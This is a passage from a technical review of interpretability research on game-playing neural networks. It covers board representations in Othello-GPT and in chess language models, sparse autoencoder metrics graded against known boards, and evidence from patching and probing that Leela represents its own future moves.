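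Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated this search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree of at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation.

They then zeroed the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern, and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal (the targets) with positions where a different pattern did (the controls). For the 48 squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targets and 0.76% of the controls. This tenfold difference suggests that the trees describe what the neurons do. But the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in more than 90% of the targets, so the model must have other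 ways of predicting it. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board, which don't fit an explanation based on local rules.

Readers of the forum report questioned whether a transformer could do much else, since replaying a game can take up to 60 sequential steps and Othello-GPT has only 8 layers. One commenter pointed out that the model can't build on finished boards from earlier moves. If the board for move 20 is complete only after layer 6, the computation for move 21 can't use it in layer 3. By the time it can, the board for move 21 should be nearly finished too, so the model has to work from partial information that is probably right. Another commenter argued that any program that runs checks in parallel looks like a collection of unrelated local tests. The whole set might still count as an algorithm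 if a short procedure could generate all the rules.

I think these replies weaken the contrast between rules of thumb and a real algorithm, at least for a network of this shape. The objection also doesn't undermine the main result, because the edits show that the model uses an internal board, however it computes that board. The model also seems to store the board fairly systematically. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), the separate probes for the 64 squares share a structure in which the square and the owner of the disc are distinct components.

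The objection does count against the claim that the model has learned the rules of Othello in a general form. If its rules are only approximate, they should fail in unusual positions. The forum report suggests that the model's rare illegal predictions might come from such positions, but doesn't test this. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, even when its top choice is legal. This total rises over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Approximate rules would explain the rise, but so would the growing number of captures to keep track of.

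*MetaOthello* (2026) offers a more direct way to test the question. It defines a family of games by their starting board, legal moves and rule for updating the board. Researchers can change how discs flip while keeping the board and notation the same, then examine what a model shares between the variants.

### Chess models that learn from human games

Random games are convenient but artificial training data. When Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on about 110,000 championship games instead, the results were worse. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even nonlinear probes misread at least 9% of squares. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and others found a more serious failure. The championship model can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. If someone replaces even a small share of its moves with other legal moves, most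 of the games it produces are invalid.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship model had seen too few games. He trained two models on 16 million human games from Lichess. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both models read each game one character at a time.

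The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, rated roughly 1300, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger one 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. In a random sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the 20th move, so the models weren't repeating games from memory.

Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of six types of piece from either side. The probes were right on 99.1% of squares for the smaller model and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with about 75% for untrained networks. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller model, but the larger model needed 12 layers to reach similar accuracy. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a model to compute the board state as early as possible and leave more layers for choosing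 a move.

To test whether the models use this board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. In one example, the model was about to move the pawn on C2. He subtracted the probe's "my pawn" vector for C2 from the activations, left the written game unchanged, and sampled five new moves. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on the board without the piece from about 41% to 92%. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit used the missing piece.

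A model could improve on this measure just by not moving the missing piece, so the illegal moves are informative too. The share of the edited model's moves that were legal on the original board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, because it sometimes moved other pieces onto squares that were still occupied. For example, it might move a queen from D3 to C2, which is legal only if the pawn on C2 is gone. So besides leaving the pawn alone, the model treated its square as empty. The edit was imprecise, though, and also made the other pawns less distinct in the model's internal board.

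A model that predicts moves in human games should also do better if it can estimate how strong the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, which was never given the ratings, and 69.3% of the time on an untrained model.

He then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference as a skill vector. Subtracting it reduced the larger model's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the score only slightly in normal games, to 72.3%, but raised it from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

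According to Karvonen, the random moves look like the work of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. His skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low skill, which supports this explanation. The edit therefore seems to bring out ability that the model already had. So a model that imitates people can play much worse than its internal computations would allow.

Later studies test board tracking in chess more systematically. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 10 million games for comparing how well different types of network reconstruct the exact position from the moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) combines board probes with adversarial sequences of moves.

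Evidence that a model tracks the current board does not show that it looks ahead. Legal moves in Othello depend only on the discs on the board and whose turn it is, and the main Othello-GPT was trained on random games, so planning would not have helped it predict moves. Karvonen's models were trained on games played by people who did calculate, so representing possible continuations might help them predict moves, but his experiments cover only the current position and the players' strength. Leela is given the current position, which these models have to reconstruct, and Jenner and colleagues looked inside it for representations of future moves.

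### Using known boards to grade sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are hard to evaluate on a language model because nobody has a correct list of the concepts they should find. Researchers usually check how few features are active at once and how well the model still works when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its original activations. Neither measure shows whether the features correspond to anything meaningful.

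*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used Othello-GPT and one of the chess models to get around this problem. Both models represent the board, so a good autoencoder should find features for it. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on the activations after layer 6, and compared their features with facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128.

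Their first metric, coverage, asks whether each fact has a feature of its own. They count a feature $f$ as on when it exceeds some fraction $t$ of its maximum value, and calculate how well this predicts each fact $g$ in the list $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \max_{f,\,t}\ F_1(f,t;\,g)$$

Each fact thus gets the F1 score of its best feature, and coverage is the average over all the facts.

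The second metric, board reconstruction, measures how well the features together recover the position. The researchers use 1,000 games to list the facts that each feature indicates with at least 95% precision. In 1,000 other games, they mark a fact as true whenever any feature linked to it is on, and compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

| | Linear probe | Best autoencoder, trained network | Best autoencoder, untrained network |
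|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The low scores on untrained networks show that the autoencoders found something the models had learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction probably arises because some features represent common arrangements of pieces. For instance, a feature for a castled king would indicate the contents of several squares with high precision, but miss many other positions with a king on the same square. It would help reconstruct the board without reliably detecting any single fact about it.

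Linear probes do better on both metrics, so the autoencoders miss some information in the activations. The comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders, because the researchers train the probes on the correct answers. But autoencoders are most useful when no one has the correct answers, and in that case users could not tell what the autoencoders had missed.

Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features scored equally well on the older metrics, but the new metrics also showed that the larger ones recovered more of the board. The main weakness of the new metrics is that researchers still choose the list of facts, so an autoencoder could score badly because it found real concepts that weren't on the list. The scores also apply only to these two games, although Lin and colleagues later used written chess rules in a similar way to check sparse features in Leela.

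Cao and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help detect illegal moves in an Othello game from the model's activations. Their detector uses no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and compares the shifts before and after the move being tested. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scored the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using features from the best of eight types of autoencoder raised this to about 75%, though the scores of legal and illegal moves still overlapped considerably.

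## Evidence that Leela represents its own future moves

In the starting position of the example puzzle, White's rook is on d4 and a black pawn blocks the h-file. White can checkmate by moving the rook to h4 only after the knight moves to g6 and the pawn captures it, opening the file. If Leela plays the knight move because it leads to this checkmate, its activations for the starting position should contain information about the rook move, and removing that information should make the knight move less likely.

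The policy head scores a move from the vectors for its two squares, so Jenner and colleagues looked for information about future moves on the squares of those moves, which are d4 and h4 for the rook move. Researchers can test for this information by interfering with one square at a time, but these experiments would miss a network that looks ahead and keeps the information somewhere else.

### Selecting the puzzles

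Most positions are unsuitable for the test because a rule of thumb may be enough to find a good move, or several continuations may be equally sensible. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves, and filtered them using Leela and Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, less than half a percent of Leela's number.

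The researchers kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of 10% or less and Leela gave each of them at least 50%. The networks evaluate each position separately, so in the example the small network has to miss both the knight move in the starting position and the rook move once the pawn is on g6, even though the rook move is checkmate in one. The researchers also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply is fairly obvious. Black has only one possible reply in the example, so that puzzle meets this condition automatically.

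About 22,500 puzzles (2.5% of the original set) remained, mainly because the small network could solve so many of the others. Most of the lines have three moves. Some have five or more, and Cruz later used these to test whether Leela represents moves beyond the third.

Since Leela must give the 3rd move a probability of at least 50% once it reaches that position, the move in the database is also the one Leela would play. The researchers can therefore look for Leela's own future move, and not only for a move that a stronger engine would find.

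The condition on the reply serves a similar purpose. In *38.3*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Jenner told Filan that the experiments would be much harder if the opponent had two good replies. The player's next move might depend on the reply, so the researchers wouldn't know which move to look for.

The researchers used the small network to find hard puzzles, rather than Lichess's difficulty ratings, because those ratings are based on how well people do and a puzzle that is hard for people may not be hard for a network. They chose the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles by hand, and report that they did not adjust the thresholds in response to the experimental results.

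### Altering one detail of the board

The altered boards for activation patching had to spoil the winning move for Leela while barely affecting the small network. Jenner and colleagues measured the overall change in the small network's move probabilities by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities on the original and altered boards, and $m$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

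$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the moves. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

In the example, the altered square is h6, between h4 and the black king on h8. A pawn there would block the rook's check, so White would lose the knight without getting checkmate. The small network gives the sacrifice little probability either way, so the alteration hardly affects its output.

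This way of choosing boards affects the results. When a line is forced, the easiest way to make the 1st move fail without making it look bad is to spoil something later in the line. The two boards will therefore often differ in whether the 3rd move works, and any network that chooses correctly on both must detect that difference. It is unsurprising that patching finds the difference somewhere inside Leela, so the informative results are where Leela represents it and at which layer.

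### Patching one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and averaged the effects over the dataset. In the early layers, patching the altered square has the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, patching the target square of the first move has the largest effect, because the policy head computes the move's score partly from the vector for that square. Both effects follow from how the network is built, so neither is evidence of look-ahead.

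In the middle layers, the target square of the 3rd move becomes important, which the architecture doesn't explain. In the example, the largest effect shifts from h6 to h4 and then to g6. Over the whole dataset, patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10 reduces the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average (±0.04, two standard errors), enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

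For comparison, the researchers took the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the 1st move's target. The average of these maxima in layer 10 was only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. This comparison is fairly strict because the most damaging square is picked after the fact, separately for each puzzle, whereas the line of play fixes the 3rd move's target in advance. If that target mattered only because it was in a busy part of the board, other busy squares should often matter as much. Jenner told Filan that he thought this explanation unlikely for the same reason.

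The effect varies a lot between puzzles. According to Jenner, the effects tend to be large where they occur, often reducing a move's probability from 50% or 60% to around 10%, but some puzzles show no effect. The researchers examined some of these exceptions by hand and could explain many of them. Jenner conceded to Filan that such explanations perhaps shouldn't convince readers, and called the inconsistency one of the big reasons for skepticism.

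Leela seems to store most of the information on target squares, and the researchers don't know why. The policy head also uses the source square, yet source squares matter much less in the experiments, for both the 1st and 3rd moves.

The squares of the opponent's move have no comparable effect either, which is hard to explain if Leela follows the line move by move. The rook can't give check on h4 until the pawn has left the h-file, so the combination depends on the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles. They also point out that suppressing the opponent's best reply need not make the first move worse.

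The method could also explain this result. Patching detects only what differs between the two boards, and with an extra pawn on h6, Black would still have to take the knight. Patching in information about that capture from the altered board would therefore change nothing, even if Leela relied heavily on it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that probes can read the 2nd move's target square from Leela's activations, even though patching that square has no significant direct effect. The patching results are therefore weak evidence that Leela ignores the reply.

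### An attention head that connects the two moves

If information about the rook move is on h4 in layer 10, and the score of the knight move depends on g6, an attention head has to carry that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues therefore patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. The head L12H12 had a much larger average effect than any other. Vasil Georgiev, one of the researchers, had been the first to notice this head and conjecture what it does.

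Georgiev's conjecture concerns the attention weight that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). In 29.8% of the puzzles, this weight is the largest of the 4,096 in L12H12. If every weight were equally likely to be the largest, the figure would be about 0.02%.

The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", referring to the order of moves in the game. The network has vectors for both g6 and h4 at every layer, and the head copies information from the square of the later move to the square of the earlier one.

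To test whether Leela needs this connection, they set its weight to zero and changed nothing else. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less damage. This helps to rule out general disruption as the cause, because removing 4,095 weights should disturb the network at least as much as removing one. Jenner also told Filan that zeroing an entire randomly chosen head has very little effect.

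Patching the 3rd move's target square has large effects around layers 10 and 11, while patching the 1st move's target square has the larger effect after layer 12. This order is also consistent with L12H12 transferring information between the two squares.

In most puzzles, however, removing this weight has an effect of 1.5 or less. Leela must either have other ways of moving the information or find many of these moves without that information. Jenner and colleagues accept that other heads may also carry information from later moves to earlier ones. L12H12 was the easiest to find because it has a large effect by itself.

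### Heads that follow the movement of the pieces

To determine that the rook move is worth preparing for, Leela would also need some information about what the rook does on h4. Jenner and colleagues looked for this information in heads whose attention patterns resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. By inspecting patterns in random positions by hand, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. These make up more than a fifth of the network's heads and are spread fairly evenly over its layers.

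Unlike the June 2024 preprint by Jenner and colleagues, the published version also explains why the researchers left out the other pieces. The dataset contains too few puzzles that begin with a king move. Pawns move one way and capture another, and different heads seem to handle the two cases. Leela has few queen heads, if any, probably because it combines rook and bishop heads for the queen.

A rook head connects h4 with the squares that a rook on h4 could reach. The researchers hypothesized that Leela uses such heads to work out the consequences of the 3rd move. To test this, they blocked the information leaving the move's target square in all the heads that match the piece making the move. In the example, they would set to zero every weight in the 29 rook heads through which a square receives information from h4, except the weight for d4. The rook starts on d4, so that weight may help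 Leela represent the move itself. The intervention is meant to leave the move available but hide its consequences.

The example illustrates the procedure but was not part of this experiment. The researchers used only puzzles whose line continues after the 3rd move, because a line that ends there in checkmate leaves nothing more to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, blocking the matching heads reduced the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other types of piece, or blocking the matching heads at a random square, had little effect.

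This 60% isn't comparable with the figure of just over 10% for L12H12. The intervention behind the 60% removes 1,827 weights across the whole network for a rook move (63 in each of 29 heads), whereas the L12H12 experiment removes one. The two experiments also use different sets of puzzles.

The controls show that both the type of piece and the square matter. They are weaker evidence that the *future move* matters, because a random square is often unimportant. A better control would be a square in an equally busy part of the board that the same rook could reach but that plays no part in the winning line. Blocking rook heads presumably also removes ordinary information about the present position, such as what now stands on h4. Jenner and colleagues say that these heads probably serve many simpler functions.

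Even if the heads do analyze future moves, it's unclear what procedure they are part of. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. Leela might start from an attractive checkmate and choose a move that sets it up, or it might evaluate several first moves by what could follow each one. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that the target square of the 3rd move holds important information, but not that the network encodes which move will be played there. Jenner and colleagues tested whether it does with a probe modeled on an attention head.

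Leaving aside the extra scores from smolgen, L12H12 decides how much the 1st move's target should receive from the 3rd move's target by computing

$$\left(W_K h^{11}_{t_3}\right)\cdot\left(W_Q h^{11}_{t_1}\right)$$

where $h^{11}_i$ is the vector for square $i$ after layer 11, $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned query and key matrices. The score is often high for exactly this pair of squares, so a product of this form must be able to pick out the 3rd move's target. The researchers could have used the head's own scores as predictions, but training had not optimized the head for that purpose. They trained new matrices of the same shape instead:

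$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h^L_y)^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h^L_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Here $y$ runs over the 64 squares, $L$ is the layer, $U$ and $V$ are the new matrices and $c$ is a learned bias. The softmax converts the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe receives $t_1$ from Leela's own output, so in the example it is given the knight's destination, g6, and has to predict h4.

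A second probe of the same form then predicts $s_3$, the square from which the 3rd move starts:

$$\Pr(s_3=y\mid t_3)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h^L_y)^{\top}U'^{\top}V'\,h^L_{t_3}+c'\right)$$

Given h4, the second probe should pick out d4. The researchers trained it with the correct value of $t_3$ but tested it with the first probe's prediction.

Researchers call such a probe bilinear because it is linear in each of the two vectors it multiplies. The linear probes for Othello-GPT use a weighted sum of one vector, so they could not express a relation between two squares in this way. The bilinear probe is still fairly simple, with 49,152 weights in $U$ and $V$ combined, compared with 589,824 in an unrestricted matrix linking two vectors of 768 numbers. Changing the size of the matrices had little effect on accuracy.

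The researchers trained a separate probe on each layer, using 70% of the puzzles, and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela reaches only 15%. Both figures measure how often the probe correctly predicts the target square of the 3rd move. In the abstract, Jenner and colleagues describe the 92% as accuracy in predicting the optimal move, but they give no separate figure for how often the probe also gets the source square right.

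The comparison with a random-weight network shows that the probe alone can't account for the 92% accuracy, but it is a weak test. Training gives a network many kinds of chess knowledge, some of which would help a probe guess where the next important move will land. A stronger comparison would use a trained network that fails these puzzles. If a probe on that network did much worse, the 92% would reflect something specific to solving them. The puzzles also make prediction easier, since each has a fairly obvious reply and Leela finds the player's moves. In ordinary positions there may be no single 3rd move to predict.

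Jenner told Filan that the probing result on its own would be very suggestive but hard to interpret. It is plainly about future moves, but it is only a correlation. The interventions are causal, but they need some interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead. One could combine the strengths of both by editing Leela's representation of the 3rd move and checking whether the 1st move changes accordingly. Nanda and colleagues managed this kind of edit with Othello-GPT's representation of the discs.

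The attempts on Leela were less successful. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela's moves worse, but so did random changes. The researchers did not show that adding a direction from the probe could make Leela switch to a particular alternative, so the probe may be reading different information from that which makes the square important in the patching experiment.

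### The value head and the published claims

The published version, unlike the preprint, repeats the patching and ablation experiments with the value head. The researchers measured changes in Leela's predicted log odds of winning and found much the same pattern. Removing L12H12 lowers these log odds by 0.49, about as much as it lowers the log odds of the right move. The only new finding is that another head, L14H3, is very important to the value but not to the policy.

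The value head combines information from all 64 squares, so the results can't be due only to the policy head's reliance on two squares. But both heads use the same 15 layers, so the value head provides a second measurement of the same computation, not an independent replication.

Jenner and colleagues call their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint and "clear evidence" in the published version, though the main numbers are the same. On their conference poster, they go further and state that transformers can learn to implement look-ahead in a single pass. The published wording is the easiest to defend, because a proof would have to exclude every other explanation, and Jenner acknowledged to Filan that it is hard to be sure none exists. It is still disputed whether Leela could produce the same results by recognizing patterns several moves long.

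### How the choice of puzzles limits the results

The filtering favored puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. Usually the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the example. Sacrifices may be especially hard for the small network, which would explain why selecting puzzles that it fails favored them.

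Jenner and colleagues report results separately for the roughly 18,700 puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square and the roughly 3,800 in which they don't. The effects are generally much stronger in the first group, so the averages for the whole dataset mostly describe sacrifices. The researchers suggest that sacrifices may be more important for Leela, or that some of the components they found specialize in them.

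Most results show the same but weaker pattern in the second group, except those for L12H12. When the squares differ, removing the one weight between the 3rd and 1st moves does less damage than removing the other 4,095, which reverses the main finding. The head may have a different function in these positions. Cruz, who used the same network and puzzles, also found that L12H12 matters most when the reply captures on the square just entered.

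In the example, g6 is the target of both the knight move and the pawn's capture, so L12H12 could be sending information to the square of either move. In puzzles where these squares differ, the researchers found that cutting the connection from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd's had even less effect than cutting the one to the 1st's. They conclude that the 1st move's square is probably the one that matters. This is plausible, since the policy head uses that square to score the move. But L12H12 may be doing something else in those puzzles, so the check can't settle which square matters in a sacrifice.

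Restricting the dataset to solved puzzles also limits what the experiments can show. In the preprint, Jenner and colleagues justify the restriction by saying that there is no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line in a puzzle it fails. In the published version, they argue more carefully that Leela may be following a wrong line in such puzzles, and that there are too many wrong lines to know which to look for. Neither argument shows that the best line is absent when Leela fails, and Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the experiments on puzzles that Leela gets wrong. With only solved puzzles, researchers also can't check whether a clearer representation of the third move makes Leela more likely to find the first.

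The experiments also don't measure how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game, where most positions are less tactical than these puzzles. Jenner told Filan he guesses that Leela always looks ahead to some extent, because it is probably hard for a neural network to switch a mechanism off completely in some positions and not in others. Where heuristics already settle the choice, the look-ahead would have little influence on the output. The interventions can't test this guess, because they detect look-ahead only when removing it changes the move probabilities or the evaluation. Researchers could still use a probe to look for later moves in quiet positions, but they would first need a way to know which line Leela was considering.

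## How far ahead Leela looks, and whether it weighs several lines

Jenner and colleagues looked for one line per puzzle, and only as far as its 3rd move. Cruz used the same network to find out how much further ahead Leela represents moves, and whether it also represents a second line that it might play instead.

Cruz writes in the abstract that the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead". This count includes the opponent's moves and the move Leela is about to choose. Leela makes the 1st, 3rd, 5th and 7th moves, so the 7th comes only three of its own turns after the current one.

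### Sorting puzzles by the shape of the line

Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares the pieces land on, numbered in the order in which they first appear. In the running example, the knight lands on g6 (square 1), the pawn captures it there (square 1 again), and the rook lands on h4 (square 2), so the label is 112. If Black's reply had landed on a different square, the label would be 123. If the rook move weren't checkmate, and Black took the rook on h4 and White answered on a third square, the label would be 11223. An M in front marks lines that lead to checkmate and an N marks the rest, so the running example belongs to M112.

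The labels leave out the squares that the pieces move from. To check whether this omission matters, Cruz split the 112 puzzles by whether the 3rd move lands on the square the first piece has just left, the square the capturing piece has just left, or neither. Patching gave much the same results in all three cases, and patching the source squares had little effect.

Leela seems to handle puzzles differently depending on which moves share a target square, and an average over all puzzles hides this. In group 112, patching the output of L12H12 reduces the log odds of the right move by 0.73, which would take a move from 50% to about 33%. In groups 122 and 123, no head has a large effect. In group 111, where all three moves land on one square, the heads L11H10 and L11H13 matter more. Cruz also separates five-move lines such as 11234 from the three-move 112 puzzles, which Jenner and colleagues had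 grouped together because they split their results only by whether the first two moves share a target square.

The drawback is that some groups are small. Cruz analyzed every group with more than 50 puzzles and dropped the others, but some of the analyzed groups have only a few dozen puzzles more than that minimum.

### The 5th and 7th moves

In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the target square of the 5th move makes Leela less likely to find the 1st. The size of the effect varies a great deal, as three groups that all begin with a capture on the first square show:

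| Group | Moves 3 to 5 | Effect of patching the 5th move's square | L12H12 brings information to the 1st move's square mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11223 | Leela moves, the opponent captures on that square, Leela moves elsewhere | Strong | the 5th move's square |
| 11234 | Three moves to three different squares | Moderate | the 3rd and 5th moves' squares |
| 11233 | Leela moves, the opponent moves elsewhere, Leela captures there | Weak | the 3rd move's square |

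Cruz proposes a general rule for any three successive moves that start with one of Leela's own. The last of the three matters most when the opponent captures on the square Leela moved to and Leela then moves elsewhere (AAC). It matters less when all three squares differ (ABC), and least when Leela captures on the square the opponent has just reached (ACC). The 3rd move follows this order in three-move puzzles, and the 5th follows it in several other groups. For the 7th move, ACC is still the weakest, but the other two are about equal. The rule fails for the 3rd move in groups 11223, 12334 and 12223, where the move's square has about the same effect, although the rule predicts strong, moderate and weak effects respectively.

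The order has at least two possible explanations. Recapturing a piece is often an obvious move, so Leela may need to work out less about it in advance. The altered boards could also produce the pattern, because patching detects only what differs between the original and altered boards. If the alterations tend to spoil the 3rd move in some groups and the 5th in others, the effects would differ even if Leela treated every group alike. Sorting the altered boards by the move they spoil would help distinguish these explanations.

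To test the 7th move, Cruz assembled a new set of about 2,200 puzzles whose line is exactly seven moves long. Patching the 7th move's square has a small but not negligible effect in most groups, and Cruz concludes that seven moves is probably near the limit of how far Leela can look ahead.

The way Cruz selected these puzzles makes the limit uncertain. Long puzzles are rare, so Cruz relaxed the filters. The weaker network could now give the correct first move a probability of up to 20% (Cruz puts the earlier maximum at 5%, Jenner and colleagues at 10%), and it no longer had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. Leela still had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but Cruz lists no such condition for the 5th and 7th. In some of these puzzles, Leela may therefore predict a different continuation from the one in the database. Its representation of its own 7th move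 would then be on another square, and the experiment would miss it. The weak effect is therefore good evidence that some information reaches the 7th move, but weaker evidence that the amount is small.

The probe results are similar. In group 1123456, probe accuracy falls with each further move, and for the 7th move it is only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Accuracy rises through the layers and then drops sharply at the last one, probably because the output heads require information about the next move but little about later ones.

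In group 12345, probes can read the squares of both sides' moves with high accuracy, generally highest at layer 13. Patching the square of the opponent's 4th move has no significant direct effect, as with the 2nd move. Probes also read that square less accurately than the square of Leela's own 5th move, which is odd if Leela works out the line one move at a time, since the 5th move often depends on the 4th. Leela might represent its own future moves more clearly than the opponent's replies, or it might find a promising later move without first working out the reply. Probes on the random network are also noticeably more accurate for the first two moves than for later ones, so part of the decline with distance doesn't come from what Leela has learned.

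### Which heads carry the information

L12H12 brings information to the 1st move's square from the squares of later moves at different distances. In the groups 11223 and 11234, the information comes from the 5th move's square as well as, or instead of, the 3rd's. In a few seven-move groups, including 1123456, a little comes directly from the 7th. Cruz suggests that the head responds to the shape of three successive moves wherever they fall in the line, and that when the shape occurs twice, the later occurrence usually takes precedence. If so, training produced one mechanism that works at several distances rather than a separate mechanism for each.

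The evidence for this is suggestive but has exceptions. Under the rule, the head should draw mainly on the 5th move's square in group 12334, but it draws on the 3rd's. In group 12344, it should draw at least partly on the 3rd move's square, but it appears to do something else entirely. Cruz reports these exceptions and presents the rule as a hypothesis. Because Cruz appears to have found the rule in the same groups that support it, new puzzles would be a fairer test.

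Two other heads also carry information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's. L12H17 does this in five-move lines that open with a capture on the first square, mainly when the 4th and 5th moves land on different squares. In 11231, where the 5th move returns to the first square, Leela relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12. L12H17 has little effect in three-move puzzles. L13H3 plays a similar role in lines such as 11223 and 11233, but its effect is smaller. These descriptions are also incomplete, since L12H17 has a strong effect in 11222 and 12223, which don't fit its pattern, and no head has a distinctly large effect in 12233 and 12234.

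L12H12 and L12H17 also seem to specialize by whether a puzzle leads to checkmate. Cutting L12H12's connection from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's does more damage in puzzles that lead to mate, while L12H17 matters more in those that don't. Higher stakes in mating lines wouldn't explain both results. A sacrifice that leads to mate is a disaster if the mate fails, so losing the same information could change Leela's choice by more, but that should make L12H17 matter more in mating lines too.

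The heads might also work in sequence. In 11223, L12H12 brings information from the 5th move's square to the 3rd's as well as to the 1st's. A head acts only once in each pass through the network, so L12H12 can't then send that information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's. L13H3 could complete the relay, because it is one layer later and carries information between those two squares in this group. Researchers could test this by blocking the first step and checking whether L13H3 still has the same effect.

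Attention heads L11H10 and L11H13 remain unexplained. Patching their output has an effect in group 111 and some longer groups, but cutting their connections between the squares of the line has very little effect.

### Two lines in one position

To test whether Leela compares different lines, Cruz searched all 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess database for positions where it might do so. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After each, it had to give at least 70% to one reply and at least 70% to one follow-up. One of the two lines had to be the winning one, and Leela's own moves in the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz excluded lines ending in checkmate because Leela seems to treat them differently. These and a few other conditions left 609 puzzles, or about one in 6,700.

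Cruz describes the two moves as about equally good, but only one wins, so Leela is weighing the right move against a wrong one.

Cruz patches in one square at a time from the altered board, which makes the first moves of both lines, A and B, worse. Patching the target square of B's first move consistently makes A's first move more likely, and vice versa. This is expected because the patch directly lowers B's score and the probabilities must add up to 1. The more informative result is that patching the square of B's *3rd* move often makes A's *1st* move more likely, and vice versa.

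The result suggests that Leela holds information about two continuations and links each to its own first move. If Leela represented only its top line, interfering with a later move of the other line should have no effect. If the square mattered because it was in a busy part of the board, the interference should tend to hurt both first moves.

It doesn't follow that Leela compares them. Write $z_A$ and $z_B$ for the logits of the two first moves and $z_c$ for those of the other legal moves. The log odds of A are then

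$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}=z_A-\log\Big(e^{z_B}+\sum_{c\neq A,B}e^{z_c}\Big)$$

Lowering $z_B$ raises the log odds of A even if $z_A$ does not change. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B has 40% and all other moves together have 10%. If patching lowers $z_B$ by 1.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, A rises to about 73%. This requires only two stored patterns, each supporting its own move, and a final step that turns scores into probabilities.

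Cruz's ordinary patching results show this effect. In the last layer, patching the target square of Leela's top move on the altered board makes the right move less likely, simply because a rival move has become more likely.

The ratio of A's probability to that of a third move C would separate the two possibilities, because it depends only on $z_A-z_C$ and a change in B's score alone can't affect it. If patching B's 3rd move also raised A relative to C, the lines would be interacting inside the network. Log odds can't be used to tell, because they mix changes in A's own score with changes in its rivals' scores.

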